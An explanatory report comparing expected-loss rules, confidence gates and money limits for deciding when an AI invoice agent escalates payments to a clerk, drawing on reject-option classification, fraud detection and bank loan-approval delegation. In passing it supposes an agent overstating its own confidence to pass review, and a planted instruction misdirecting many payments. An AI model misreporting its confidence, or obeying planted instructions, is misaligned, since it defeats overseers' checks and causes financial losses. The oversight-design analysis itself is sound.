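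Shaikh also tested a simpler version with a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62.3% alone and the larger one 80.9%. With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7%. It generated about 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone because it abandoned many failing attempts early. Deciding only after each attempt was complete gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The saving in money would be smaller, since the token count weights both models' tokens equally. The test also covered only one pair of models.

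For an invoice agent, the tokens saved would be worth little compared with a $5 review. The greater benefit is that the agent could stop before an irreversible step, for example when it can't find the purchase order, and pass the clerk what it has gathered. But stopping early means relying on a less informative estimate. In the programming test, the estimate was barely better than chance at the start of a task and most informative at the end, where its area under the ROC curve reached 0.76.

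The method fails when the agent is wrong and shows no sign of doubt. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When he did this to 30% of the failing tasks, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system was making more mistakes. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the signals no longer distinguish those failing tasks from successful ones. He concludes that developers should improve the accuracy of the estimate before they refine the rule that uses it.

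## The case for combining the two: acting when the expected loss is below the cost of review

The expected-loss rule sends an invoice to the clerk when the average loss from paying it unchecked is greater than the cost of a review. That loss depends on both the invoice's amount and how likely the invoice is to be wrong, while a confidence gate or a money limit alone uses only one of these.

### Deriving the rule

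The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess a character, or reject it and leave it to a person. In papers from 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied when the machine should reject a character, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the 1970 paper with the version based on losses. Suppose a correct reading has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of d. If the best guess is right with probability p, guessing has an expected loss of 1 − p. The machine should therefore reject when 1 − p is greater than d, as *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) explains. If d is 0.1, it should guess only when its best guess is at least 90% likely to be right.

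In Chow's simplest case, every error causes the same loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assigned a separate loss to each kind of error and noted that the loss can also vary from case to case. He recommends choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. A bank that approves a fraudulent card transaction loses the full amount, so it can be rational to refuse a large transaction that is probably legitimate.

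For the invoice agent, let p be the probability that a payment is right, L the stake, and c the cost of a review. Paying without a check loses (1 − p) × L on average. A review costs c, assuming for now that the clerk catches every error and that waiting costs nothing extra. The company should escalate when

(1 − p) × L > c

or, rearranged, when

p < 1 − c/L

If a review costs $5, the agent needs to be 90% sure to pay $50 without one, 99% sure to pay $500 and 99.9% sure to pay $5,000. It always pays amounts below $5, however unsure it is, because a mistake would lose less than the review costs. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019) makes the same point about fraud teams, that spending $50 to investigate a $5 transaction wastes money however uncertain the model is.

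Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive the same rule for bank transfers from Elkan's general formula, which has four costs. Write F for the cost of flagging a transfer and P for the cost of letting it pass, each for a good or a bad transfer. The bank should flag a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds

(F_good − P_good) / (F_good − P_good + P_bad − F_bad)

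An investigation costs c whether the transfer is good or bad, passing a good transfer costs nothing, and passing a bad one costs its amount L, so the formula becomes c / (c + L − c), which is c/L. In their example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent and an investigation costs €10. The expected loss of €100 exceeds the cost of investigating, so the bank should stop the transfer even though it is probably genuine.

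L in these formulas should be the average loss when the agent is wrong, which is usually smaller than the stake. If a wrong $2,000 invoice costs the company $300 on average, the required confidence is 98.3%. Using the full $2,000 instead raises it to 99.75%. A company that doesn't know its average loss can use the stake and accept some unnecessary reviews.

The review cost can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as c(x), a cost that depends on the case x. If checking a builder's forty-line invoice takes $20 of the clerk's time, the agent needs 96% confidence to pay $500 without review, compared with 99% for a simple invoice for the same amount.

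If the clerk can check only 30 invoices a day, the company can sort the day's invoices by expected loss and send the clerk the top 30. A money limit in effect sorts them by amount, and a confidence gate by the chance of error.

### When one input is enough

Suppose the agent is equally reliable on every invoice. Then p is a constant, and the only thing that differs between invoices is the amount. The company should escalate when

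L > c/(1 − p)

which is a money limit. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, the best limit is $500, and if it gets 2% wrong, the best limit is $250. So the formula gives a company a way to set its limit from a measured error rate.

If every action has the same stake, the confidence threshold 1 − c/L is constant, so the best rule is a confidence gate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses such a rule for content moderation. A separate estimator scores each label a language model assigns, and the threshold for sending a post to a person depends on the cost of an undetected error and the cost of a human review. The review cost is the time the review takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. Using one cost for all errors may be a fair approximation for posts on a website, but it is a poor one for invoices that range from $40 to $40,000.

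Most companies are somewhere in between, and how much they gain from combining money at stake with confidence depends on how much both vary. If the agent's true reliability only ranges from 98.5% to 99%, the ideal money limit ranges from $333 to $500, and a single limit will do nearly as well as the full rule.

### Four invoices

Four equally common types of invoice illustrate the difference. Two are for $100 and two are for $10,000. At each amount, the agent is 99% sure of one type and 99.98% sure of the other. A review costs $5 and catches every error. The table shows the expected cost per invoice for each type under three rules.

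| Invoice and confidence | Average loss if nobody checks | Expected-loss rule | $1,000 money limit | 0.995 confidence gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 at 0.99 | $1.00 | Pay, $1.00 | Pay, $1.00 | Check, $5.00 |
| $100 at 0.9998 | $0.02 | Pay, $0.02 | Pay, $0.02 | Pay, $0.02 |
| $10,000 at 0.99 | $100.00 | Check, $5.00 | Check, $5.00 | Check, $5.00 |
| $10,000 at 0.9998 | $2.00 | Pay, $2.00 | Check, $5.00 | Pay, $2.00 |
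| Total if confidence is accurate | $103.02 | $8.02 | $11.02 | $12.02 |
| Total if 0.9998 is really 0.99 | $202.00 | $107.00 | $12.00 | $111.00 |

No other money limit or confidence gate does better than these two on the same invoices. The expected-loss rule does better than both because it skips the check on a large invoice that is almost certainly right and on a small one that is slightly doubtful. But the saving is modest, because all three rules catch the one invoice with a $100 expected loss. On the rest, the expected-loss rule beats the money limit by $3, or $750 a month for a company with 1,000 such invoices a month.

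In the last row, the agent is overconfident and gets 1% of the invoices wrong when it states a confidence of 0.9998. The expected-loss rule now costs $107, because it lets a $10,000 invoice with a true expected loss of $100 go out unchecked, while the money limit costs $12.

The expected-loss rule and the money limit treat the other three invoices identically, so the choice between them depends on the $10,000 invoice reported at 0.9998. Under the money limit it costs $5. Under the expected-loss rule it costs $2 if the report is accurate and $100 if the true figure is 0.99. If x is the chance that the report is overstated in this way, the expected-loss rule is cheaper when

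2 + 98x < 5

so x has to be below about 3%. The company gains $3 when it rightly trusts the agent and loses $95 when it wrongly does so. That is a demanding standard for a number the agent produces about itself.

### The cost of wrong probabilities

Two theorems state the problem more generally. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, who also tested how eight models decide when to escalate, consider an agent that acts when its estimated probability of being right reaches some threshold. A wrong action costs c_w and an escalation costs c_l. If the estimates are accurate, the first theorem states that

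1 − c_l/c_w

is the only threshold with the lowest expected cost. Their proof looks at what happens when the company raises the threshold slightly, from t. The cases that now go to a person each add c_l in labour and save (1 − t) × c_w in expected errors. Below the optimal threshold the saving is larger, so raising it helps, and above it the reverse is true. (The threshold is unique only if some cases fall close to it. In the four-invoice example, every gate between 0.99 and 0.9998 has the same cost.)

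The second theorem covers an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by 0.01, it acts on cases up to 0.01 below the proper threshold. By the theorem, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

Overstating confidence can cost more than understating it, though. If the agent understates its confidence, the most it can waste on any one invoice is $5 for an unnecessary review. If it overstates its confidence by 0.01, it will pay a $500 invoice when it is really 98% sure. The expected loss is then $10, which is $5 more than a review would have cost. On a $5,000 invoice, the same bias lets through payments with an expected loss of $55, or $50 more than a review. The extra cost of skipping a review can be as much as the bias times the invoice amount, so a small bias that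 hardly matters for small invoices becomes expensive for large ones.

Shaikh proves a similar bound for errors that vary from case to case. If the threshold is at the break-even point, the average extra cost is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability. In the four-invoice example the gap is 0.0098 and L is $10,000, so the bound is $98, close to the actual extra cost of $95. He recommends judging estimates by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This score penalises both poor calibration and failure to tell good cases from bad.

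The expected-loss rule also changes what a company needs from the agent. With one fixed stake, the agent only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold at 0.8, where true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A correct ranking is therefore enough for a confidence gate. The expected-loss rule, however, uses the probability itself, so an agent that stated 0.59 for invoices it nearly always gets right would send every one above about $12 to the clerk. For this reason, Höppner and colleagues assume that their scores are true probabilities.

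Elkan found that some simple classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he suggested finding a working threshold by experiment. But each invoice amount has its own threshold, so a company would have to use its own records to correct the agent's probabilities across the whole range. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. By analogy, a company might set a stricter threshold for new suppliers if the agent tends to be overconfident about them.

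A correction can also go out of date. Suppose the agent was tested when 2% of invoices were wrong, and it gives a $500 invoice a 0.8% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is $4, so the agent pays it. Then fraud raises the share of wrong invoices to 4%. Elkan's formula for adjusting probabilities to a new base rate raises this invoice's chance of being wrong to about 1.6%. The expected loss is now about $8, so the invoice should go to the clerk. The formula assumes that wrong invoices have become more common but otherwise look the same as before, which would not be true of a new kind of scam.

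Confirming a high confidence figure takes a lot of data. If an agent makes no errors in n payments, its true error rate is probably below 3/n (the usual 95% bound). To show that the agent is reliable enough to pay $500 without review, the company needs about 300 error-free payments made at the same stated confidence. For $5,000 it needs about 3,000, and for $10,000 about 6,000. Few companies have that many large invoices, and evidence from small ones may not apply to them. So the expected-loss rule is easiest to justify for small and medium payments, where the clerk's time is also a larger share of the cost.

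Fraud detection at least shows that models trained on real outcomes can supply useful probabilities. Höppner and colleagues compared ordinary models with models trained directly to minimise cost, using 284,807 card transactions (492 fraudulent) and 31,763 transactions from a large bank (506 fraudulent). On the bank's data, the cost-trained version of logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, so choosing by accuracy alone would have led the bank to a more expensive model. But every model in the comparison used the c/L threshold, so the results don't show how much that threshold saves over a fixed one. The models were also statistical ones trained on labelled fraud, which is a better source of probabilities than asking a language model how sure it is.

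### When the clerk makes mistakes or the delay costs money

So far the clerk has caught every error. If the clerk catches only a share s of them, a review saves s × (1 − p) × L, and the required confidence becomes

1 − c/(s × L)

For a clerk who catches 80% of errors, this lowers the required confidence on a $500 invoice only slightly, from 99% to 98.75%. The effect on losses is larger. In the four-invoice example with overstated confidence, the total under the money limit rises from $12 to $52, because the clerk misses a fifth of the errors on the two large invoices. Clerks can also block valid payments. If they block 2% of them, at $50 each in late fees and phone calls, the average review costs about $1 more.

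Shaikh's formula assumes instead that the reviewer decides from scratch and is right with probability q. At the last step, the agent escalates if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where γ is the cost of handing over and L is the loss from an error. If q is 1, this is the expected-loss rule. But if q is 0.99, the threshold can't exceed 99%, so an agent that is 99.5% sure would never escalate, even with $1 million at stake. Under the formula for a clerk who catches 80% of errors, the same agent would escalate, because that clerk can only improve on its decision.

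The first case better describes a clerk who looks for faults in the agent's payment, and the second better describes one who redoes the whole match by hand and may introduce new mistakes. Shaikh also concedes that his q stays the same however hard the task is. An invoice that confuses the agent may well confuse the clerk too, which would make review less useful for the invoices that reach it.

Delay matters when the company gains something by paying promptly. Suppose a supplier offers a discount of g for payment today, and the review would take until tomorrow. Escalating a valid invoice then costs the discount as well as the review, so the company should escalate when

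(1 − p) × L > c + p × g

With a 2% discount on a $1,000 invoice, the required confidence falls from 99.5% to about 97.5%. Because the discount grows with the invoice, the required confidence never rises above about 98%.

Elkan's card example has the same feature. He assumes the bank earns 2% on a legitimate transaction it approves, loses the full amount on a fraudulent one, gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent one and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. The bank should then refuse a $100 transaction when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it is above 3.8%. The threshold is 2.1% for $10,000 and barely falls further for larger amounts.

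Such benefits are easy to miscount. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known set of German loan applications: 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. The two refusals should have the same cost, because the bank is left with the same money in both cases. The error came from measuring some costs against the money the bank has and others against the profit it might have made. A company would make a similar mistake if it counted the $20 discount both as a gain from paying today and as a loss from waiting.

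### Losses the company can't absorb

Under the expected-loss rule, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $5. That reasoning works for a large company because its gains and losses average out over many payments, but a company with $60,000 in the bank might not survive a $50,000 loss to make the later payments.

Suppose this company makes a $50,000 payment every working day, out of money that customers have just paid in, and the agent is 99.995% sure of each. The expected loss is $2.50 per payment, so under the rule each one goes through without the $5 check. Over 250 working days, the company saves $1,250 in reviews and loses an average of $625 to errors. To save the remaining $625, few owners would accept a 1.2% chance each year of a mistake that wipes out most of the company's money.

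Economists often handle this by using the logarithm of wealth as its value, so that losing half of what you have is equally bad at any level of wealth. For a company with $60,000, a possible loss of $10,000 then counts as about $10,900, close to its face value. A loss of $50,000 counts as about $107,500, and a loss of $59,000 as about $246,000. The agent would now need about 99.9953% confidence to make the $50,000 payment without asking, so the agent in the example has to ask. The expected-loss rule is therefore a good approximation as long as a single payment is a small part of what the company owns.

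In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a framework for deploying language models that counts ordinary failures, such as a mistaken refund, as probability times loss. For the worst harms, they instead set a maximum probability that no savings elsewhere can justify exceeding. This cap is mainly for harms that have no defensible price, but they also allow one for failures that do, and bankruptcy is a natural candidate. Human review is then worthwhile if it saves more than it costs or if the system would exceed a cap without it.

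Such a cap is hard to meet with confidence alone. If the agent makes 250 payments a year, keeping the yearly chance of a ruinous error to 1 in 1,000 means it can be wrong on at most 4 payments in a million. By the 3/n bound, confirming that would take about 750,000 payments without an error. A money limit well below the company's reserves stops the agent from making a potentially ruinous payment alone, and it requires no evidence about the agent's reliability.

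Small payments can add up to a ruinous loss too. If the agent makes 1,000 payments of $400 and is right about each with probability 0.99, each has an expected loss of $4 and passes. The expected total loss is $4,000. If the errors are independent, the actual loss will be close to that. But if they have a common cause, such as a planted instruction that misdirects every payment, there could instead be a 1% chance of losing $400,000. The expected-loss rule applies to each payment separately and gives the same result in both cases, so it still needs a cumulative limit.

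### Separate gates and sliding thresholds

Most published designs check each input separately and escalate if any one looks bad, rather than multiplying probability by stake. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold as common triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a rule of the same form, with a spending limit added. For banks, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes levels of control that depend on the amount, the risk level and whether the action is reversible. The agent acts alone on small reversible matters, a person reviews intermediate cases afterwards and approves the largest in advance, and some actions are prohibited. The proposal leaves the thresholds to future work.

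Suppose the company sends an invoice to the clerk if it is above $1,000 or if the agent's confidence is below 0.995. If the confidence figures are accurate, the largest expected loss that can pass both gates is 0.005 × $1,000, or $5, so the gates stop everything the expected-loss rule would stop. They also stop a $20 invoice at 0.99 confidence, with an expected loss of 20 cents, and a $1,200 invoice at 0.9999, with an expected loss of 12 cents. On the four invoices the total is $15.02, which is worse than the money limit or the confidence gate alone.

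Better thresholds can't close the whole gap between separate gates and the expected-loss rule. The expected-loss rule lets the agent pay the $100 invoice at 0.99 confidence and the $10,000 invoice at 0.9998. Any pair of separate gates that passes both must accept a confidence of 0.99 and an amount of $10,000, so it also passes the $10,000 invoice at 0.99, the one that most needs a check. The lowest cost any pair can achieve is $11.02, the same as the money limit.

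Separate gates hold up well when the agent is overconfident. If the invoices reported at 0.9998 confidence really have a 0.99 chance of being correct, the gates at $1,000 and 0.995 cost $16, against $107 for the expected-loss rule, because the spending limit still stops both large invoices. A company can keep that protection and avoid many needless reviews by applying the expected-loss rule only below a money limit. Every invoice above $1,000 then goes to the clerk. Below that, the agent pays a $20 invoice at 0.99 confidence but holds an $800 invoice at 0.95, because the expected loss is $40. The agent never needs more than 99.5% confidence to pay an invoice, and the company can confirm that level of accuracy with about 600 error-free payments.

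The expected-loss rule can also handle irreversibility better than a yes-or-no gate. If the company usually recovers 90% of a mistaken payment to a regular supplier, a $5,000 error costs it $500 on average, and the required confidence falls from 99.9% to 99%. The stricter requirement still applies to payments to strangers, which the company rarely recovers.

A sliding threshold comes closer to the expected-loss rule. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it is sufficiently probable that the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence and followed a permitted method, and that it has the authority to act. The required probability depends on a severity score and never falls as severity rises. The expected-loss rule fits this form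 if severity is the stake, L, and the required probability is 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of review.

Their version is broader in one respect, since an agent can be right about an invoice and still lack the authority to pay it. They also note that steps which are each permitted may be forbidden together, such as drafting a payment instruction and then approving it. But they don't specify how the required confidence should rise with the stakes, and the paper is conceptual, with no experiments. A company could set a few bands, for example requiring 90% confidence up to $50, 99% up to $500 and 99.9% up to $5,000. If a review costs $5, these requirements are exactly right at the top of each band but too strict at the bottom, where a $60 invoice would need 99% although 92% is enough. Bands are easier to explain to staff than a formula, and they also work for harms that a company can rank but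 not put a dollar figure on.

Armesto and Kolb's worked example is simpler than their definition. A travel agent may rebook an employee's flight without human review if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. This rule sets a money limit and two other conditions, but doesn't take the agent's confidence into account.

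## How banks divide the authority to approve loans

Credit approval authority is the power a bank gives an employee or committee to approve loans of up to a set size. Supervisors expect banks to consider the borrower's risk as well as the loan's size when deciding who can approve a loan.

The simplest way to divide authority is by loan size. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) studies a large Indian bank that does this, with roughly 2,000 branches in three levels. In the paper's example, which uses invented limits, a level 1 branch can approve loans below $5,000, a level 2 branch up to $10,000 and a level 3 branch up to $20,000. If a customer asks a level 1 branch for $8,000, the branch sends the application to a regional office. Still larger loans go to a zonal office or the central office, which has no limit.

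The size of loan a branch manager can approve depends on the manager's seniority. When a branch's deposits and loans stay above a set total for eight quarters in a row, the bank upgrades the branch and appoints a more senior manager, who can approve larger loans. The bank does not base the upgrade on the branch's record of bad loans or the manager's certainty about any particular loan.

### From the board to the loan officer

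The chain of authority starts with the board of directors. The Basel Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. In the February 2025 draft of its *Principles for the Management of Credit Risk*, the board approves the bank's credit strategy and main lending policies and reviews them at least once a year. Senior managers turn those policies into procedures and assign responsibility for approvals. Directors may introduce customers to the bank, but they should not override its process for deciding who gets a loan. The Committee issued the current version in April 2025. According to the trade publication BankingHub, the revision made technical adjustments and did not change the core content.

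The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes how banks divide this authority in a handbook for its examiners, updated in June 2026. A bank's lending policy states who may approve loans, change their terms and grant exceptions. It can set each person's limit in dollars or as a percentage of the bank's capital, the money available to absorb losses. For example, a limit of 0.1% of capital is $50,000 at a bank with $50 million in capital. If losses reduce the capital to $40 million, the limit falls to $40,000 without anyone changing the policy.

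Authority can belong to one person, to two people who must both agree, or to a committee. The OCC doesn't recommend one arrangement over another. A single approver is quick and clearly accountable, but can do a lot of damage if they lack knowledge or honesty. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but is slower and makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Many banks combine these arrangements, sending larger loans to more senior people or a committee. The board generally approves any commercial loan large enough to hurt the bank if the borrower defaults.

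A limit on each loan would be easy to get around, so banks also look at exposure, the total they could lose on one borrower. Suppose a customer who already owes $7,000 asks a level 2 branch for another $6,000. Each loan is below the branch's $10,000 limit, but the exposure is $13,000, so a bank that applies the limit to exposure would send the application to a higher level. The Basel draft calls for a bank to add up its exposures to a client across all its businesses, and to treat connected borrowers, such as companies with the same owner, as one. The draft mainly addresses how much a bank lends to any one client, but a bank can use the same total to decide who must approve the next loan.

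### Amount, rating and exceptions

The supervisors all describe authority that depends on more than the loan amount. The OCC lists the size of the loan, exceptions to policy, the borrower's history and the risk rating, which is the bank's grade for how likely the borrower is to default. An older OCC booklet, *Rating Credit Risk* (2001), recommends using ratings "to determine or influence who is authorized to approve a credit". The European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, as reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, state that banks that delegate decisions should consider the size and complexity of the loan and the type and risk profile of the borrower.

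*Information, Credit, and Organization* (Liberti, Seru and Vig, 2021) examines a large multinational bank in Argentina that assigned loans to approval levels using the borrower's total credit, its risk rating and whether it was behind on its payments. The bank also considered collateral (property it can take if the borrower doesn't repay) and the length of the loan. In the bank's records, more credit, a worse rating and late payment each moved decisions to a higher level. Late payment raised the approval level by about 0.19 of a step on average, with the other factors held constant.

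An invented grid illustrates the logic. It uses the three branch limits above for the safest borrowers and assumes that the bank loses the whole exposure if a borrower defaults.

| Approver | Rating 1 (1% chance of default) | Rating 2 (2%) | Rating 3 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 branch | Up to $5,000 | Up to $2,500 | Up to $1,250 |
| Level 2 branch | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $2,500 |
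| Level 3 branch | Up to $20,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Regional office or above | Over $20,000 | Over $10,000 | Over $5,000 |

Each time a borrower's chance of default doubles, a manager's loan limit halves. A level 1 manager can therefore accept an expected loss of at most $50 on any borrower, a level 2 manager $100 and a level 3 manager $200. This resembles the expected-loss rule for invoices, but with several reviewers instead of one clerk. Senior managers' time costs more, so the bank uses it only when the expected loss is larger.

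The same calculation can include collateral. If selling the borrower's van would recover half the loan, the expected loss halves and the bank could double the limit. The Basel draft warns against relying too heavily on collateral, because whatever stops a borrower from repaying can also reduce the collateral's value. For example, a slump in the delivery business can leave a delivery firm unable to repay its loan and also lower the price of used vans.

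A loan that is an exception to the bank's policy may need a more senior approver even if it is small. Suppose the policy is to lend only to companies with three years of profits. A loan to a company with two years would be an exception. The OCC prefers policies with definite figures, like this one, to those that require a "reasonable" operating history, which leave the loan officer to decide what is reasonable. In its view, many exceptions may mean that the bank is taking more risk than it wants or that the policy is too strict, while having none may mean that the policy is too vague to break.

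### Who assigns the rating

Once authority depends on the rating, whoever assigns the rating has some control over who reviews the loan. If a loan officer assigns a 1 to a borrower who should be rated 3, a level 1 manager in the invented grid can approve up to $5,000 instead of $1,250. The true expected loss on a $5,000 loan is then $200, four times what the bank meant that manager to accept. An invoice agent would likewise have some control over who reviews an invoice if its authority depended on its stated confidence.

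According to the OCC's 2001 booklet, some banks let loan officers rate their own borrowers because the officers know them best and hear news about them first. But that closeness can cloud the officers' judgement, and their incentives often favour making loans over rating them accurately. Other banks give the job to credit officers, who are more objective but may miss things that only someone who deals with the borrower would notice. Many banks find that ratings are more accurate when a loan officer and a credit officer have to agree on them.

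The OCC expects someone independent to verify ratings, whoever assigns them, and expects banks to test their ratings against what later happened. If a bank gives 2,000 borrowers a rating that implies a 1% chance of default, about 20 should default. If 60 do, the bank should change what the rating means or how it assigns the rating. A company could run the same kind of calibration test on an agent's stated confidence. The OCC's list of useful records includes rating changes for each loan officer, which can show whether one officer's ratings keep needing correction.

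Rules can also take away the rater's discretion as bad news accumulates. In the Argentine system that Liberti and colleagues describe, each bank rated its borrowers from 1 to 5 and reported the ratings to the central bank. A bank could use its own judgement to choose between 1 and 2. It had to give at least a 3 if interest was more than 90 days late, and events such as a missed repayment of principal or a bankruptcy filing automatically led to a 4 or 5, however optimistic the loan officer was.

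The power to overrule a loan decision varies more. Under the EBA guidelines, a bank may let its head of risk management veto loan approvals, but not rejections, and should then consider extending the veto to other risk staff so that it applies at every level. *Response to consultation Paper on draft Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, a reply to the EBA's draft, said that the risk staff of some banks help to set lending policy but have no mandate to decide individual cases.

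Banks also separate approving a loan from paying it out. The OCC describes, as an example, controls that stop loan officers with lending authority from paying out the money or making the accounting entries. The staff who do those jobs typically report to someone outside the lending department. Very small banks may not have enough staff for this, so examiners look for other controls, such as checks that catch a false entry afterwards.

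By these standards, the invoice agent has too many jobs, because it proposes the payment, judges how likely the payment is to be right and sends the money. A company could leave the proposal to the agent, estimate the chance of error from its own records of past invoices, and use separate software to send the money. The estimate would still depend partly on what the agent extracted from the invoice, so the separation would be less complete than that between two bank employees who each read the loan file.

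### Where the decision-maker's own certainty comes in

The probability in a bank's risk rating is the chance that the borrower defaults, not the chance that the loan officer made the wrong decision. A bank can knowingly lend to 100 borrowers who each have a 4% chance of default, and charge enough interest to cover about four defaults, without making a mistake on any of the loans. An agent's stated confidence in an invoice payment, by contrast, is supposed to be the probability that the payment is correct.

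Two borrowers can have the same rating even though the officer is much less sure of one of them. Suppose a bakery has ten years of accounts and a 2% chance of default. A new exporter's rating also implies 2%, but the officer thinks the true figure could be anything from 0.5% to 8%. A grid based on exposure and rating sends both applications to the same approver if the exposures are equal.

Neither the OCC nor the EBA lists the approver's certainty as a factor, although the OCC allows for "other factors". Banks instead rely on facts that tend to accompany uncertainty. The exporter is new, its loan may be complex, and it may break the policy on operating history. Any of these can be a reason to send the application to someone more senior or to review the loan sooner. They are crude signs of doubt, but another employee can check them in the file.

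An officer's judgement still affects the rating, because the OCC expects ratings to reflect subjective factors such as the quality of the borrower's management. An officer who is unsure about a loan within their own limit can also ask a superior. Liberti and colleagues discuss an economic theory by Luis Garicano in which hierarchies exist so that front-line staff can handle the problems they can solve and pass the rest upwards. But certainty doesn't raise an officer's limit, so a level 1 manager who is completely sure about an $8,000 loan still can't approve it.

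A company gets the same one-way effect with an agent if it applies the expected-loss rule only below a money limit.

Automated lending is closer to the agent's situation. For products such as credit cards and car loans, many banks use software that sorts applications into four groups, which the OCC calls auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. The recommended cases generally go to a person, but most decisions on unsecured loans fall into the two automatic groups. A bank could refer applicants whose scores fall near the cutoff to a person, which would be a form of Chow's rule that a character-recognition system should decline to classify characters it is unsure of. The OCC describes broader criteria, which include the amount, the price, credit standards and exceptions to policy. The bank's managers have to approve these criteria in advance.

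Under the EBA guidelines, a bank's decision framework should state the powers and limits of any automated model, just as it does for each human decision-maker. A European bank using a lending agent would therefore need to add the agent to its existing framework, but would not need an entirely new kind of permission rule.

### What changed when a bank could check its borrowers

The best evidence on what makes a bank delegate more comes from the Argentine bank. Argentina's central bank ran a credit registry that showed lenders a borrower's debts, collateral and ratings at other banks. Before July 1998, the central bank shared information only on borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total or had a rating of 3 or worse. Then a switch to CD-ROMs made distribution cheap enough to include nearly everyone. The change came without warning and let lenders see information on about 540,000 more borrowers.

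About 1,300 of them were business customers of the bank that Liberti and colleagues studied, making up about 57% of its borrowers but only about 12% of its lending. The researchers compared these newly visible borrowers with the bank's other customers, whose records were already in the registry. They followed 2,227 borrowers for 15 quarters, five before the change and ten after it.

They measured delegation by the number of approval layers a loan needed. A loan had one layer if the loan officer could approve it alone, two if it needed the division manager's approval, and three if it needed approval from the head of corporate lending.

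| Average layers of approval | Before July 1998 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Newly visible borrowers | 2.12 | 1.19 |
| Borrowers already in the registry | 2.22 | 2.04 |

Before the change, a typical loan in either group went to the division manager. Afterwards, loan officers decided most loans to the newly visible borrowers on their own. After adjusting for loan size, rating, and differences among borrowers and among officers, the researchers estimate that the registry removed 0.64 of a layer, with an uncertainty range of about 0.3 to 1.0.

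The bank's old formula can't explain the drop, because when the researchers applied it to loans made after July 1998, it gave higher approval levels for the newly visible borrowers than the bank actually used. The bank was also lending these borrowers more money, which under its rules should have sent their loans to higher levels for approval. Delegation took longer to change than loan sizes and interest rates did, which makes sense if the bank first used the new information and then reconsidered who needed to be involved in approving loans.

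The bank gave its officers more authority when the registry's records supported its view of a borrower, and less when they contradicted it. Other banks had rated about 9% of the newly visible borrowers worse than the bank had, and loans to those borrowers came to need about 0.3 more layers of approval. Loans to the rest came to need about 0.7 fewer.

There are two explanations for this, and the study can't distinguish between them. The registry may have made it harder for a loan officer to justify a bad loan to a favoured customer, so managers had less reason to look at each case. Or it may have made borrowers easier to assess, so officers needed less help. The registry could also have revealed which officers were good at their jobs, but the researchers found stronger support for explanations based on its information about borrowers and their collateral.

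Under either explanation, the officers gained authority without having to report more confidence. For an invoice agent, the nearest equivalent would be a record the agent can't write to, such as the warehouse's list of goods received. The company might let the agent pay $2,000 alone when the invoice matches that list and $500 when it doesn't. This would probably save the clerk more time than rewording the request for the agent's confidence figure.

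In divisions with many newly visible borrowers, the bank's managers also spent more of their saved time looking for new clients. Profits on those borrowers rose and defaults stayed about the same, but the registry improved the bank's choice of borrowers at the same time, so the study doesn't show that delegation caused either result. It also covers only one bank in one country in the 1990s, and the registry gave that bank an unusually good outside check.

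### Where an agent differs from a loan officer

How loan officers are paid affects how they lend. The OCC warns that bonuses based on loan volume can lead a bank to take risks it otherwise wouldn't, and its examiners look at whether pay also reflects loan quality. The Basel draft makes the board responsible for keeping pay consistent with the bank's credit strategy. An AI agent gets no bonus, but its training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't change that training the way a bank can rewrite a bonus plan.

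Banks also match authority to expertise, and an officer who wants a higher limit has years to build a record and a reason to protect it. That record stays with the officer, but a developer may replace an agent's model, and the error rate that the company measured then describes a system it no longer uses. The agent's limit should arguably drop back whenever the model changes, until the company has tested the new one. Under the EBA guidelines, banks should consider time limits on the powers they delegate to people, which is a mild version of the same idea.

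A loan officer who falsifies a file can lose their job and may face prosecution. An agent can't be punished, so that threat can't keep it honest. The Basel draft says banks should keep a clear record of which people or committees contributed to each credit decision and which made it. If an agent made a payment alone, the responsible person would have to be whoever set the agent's limit, who may never have seen the invoice.

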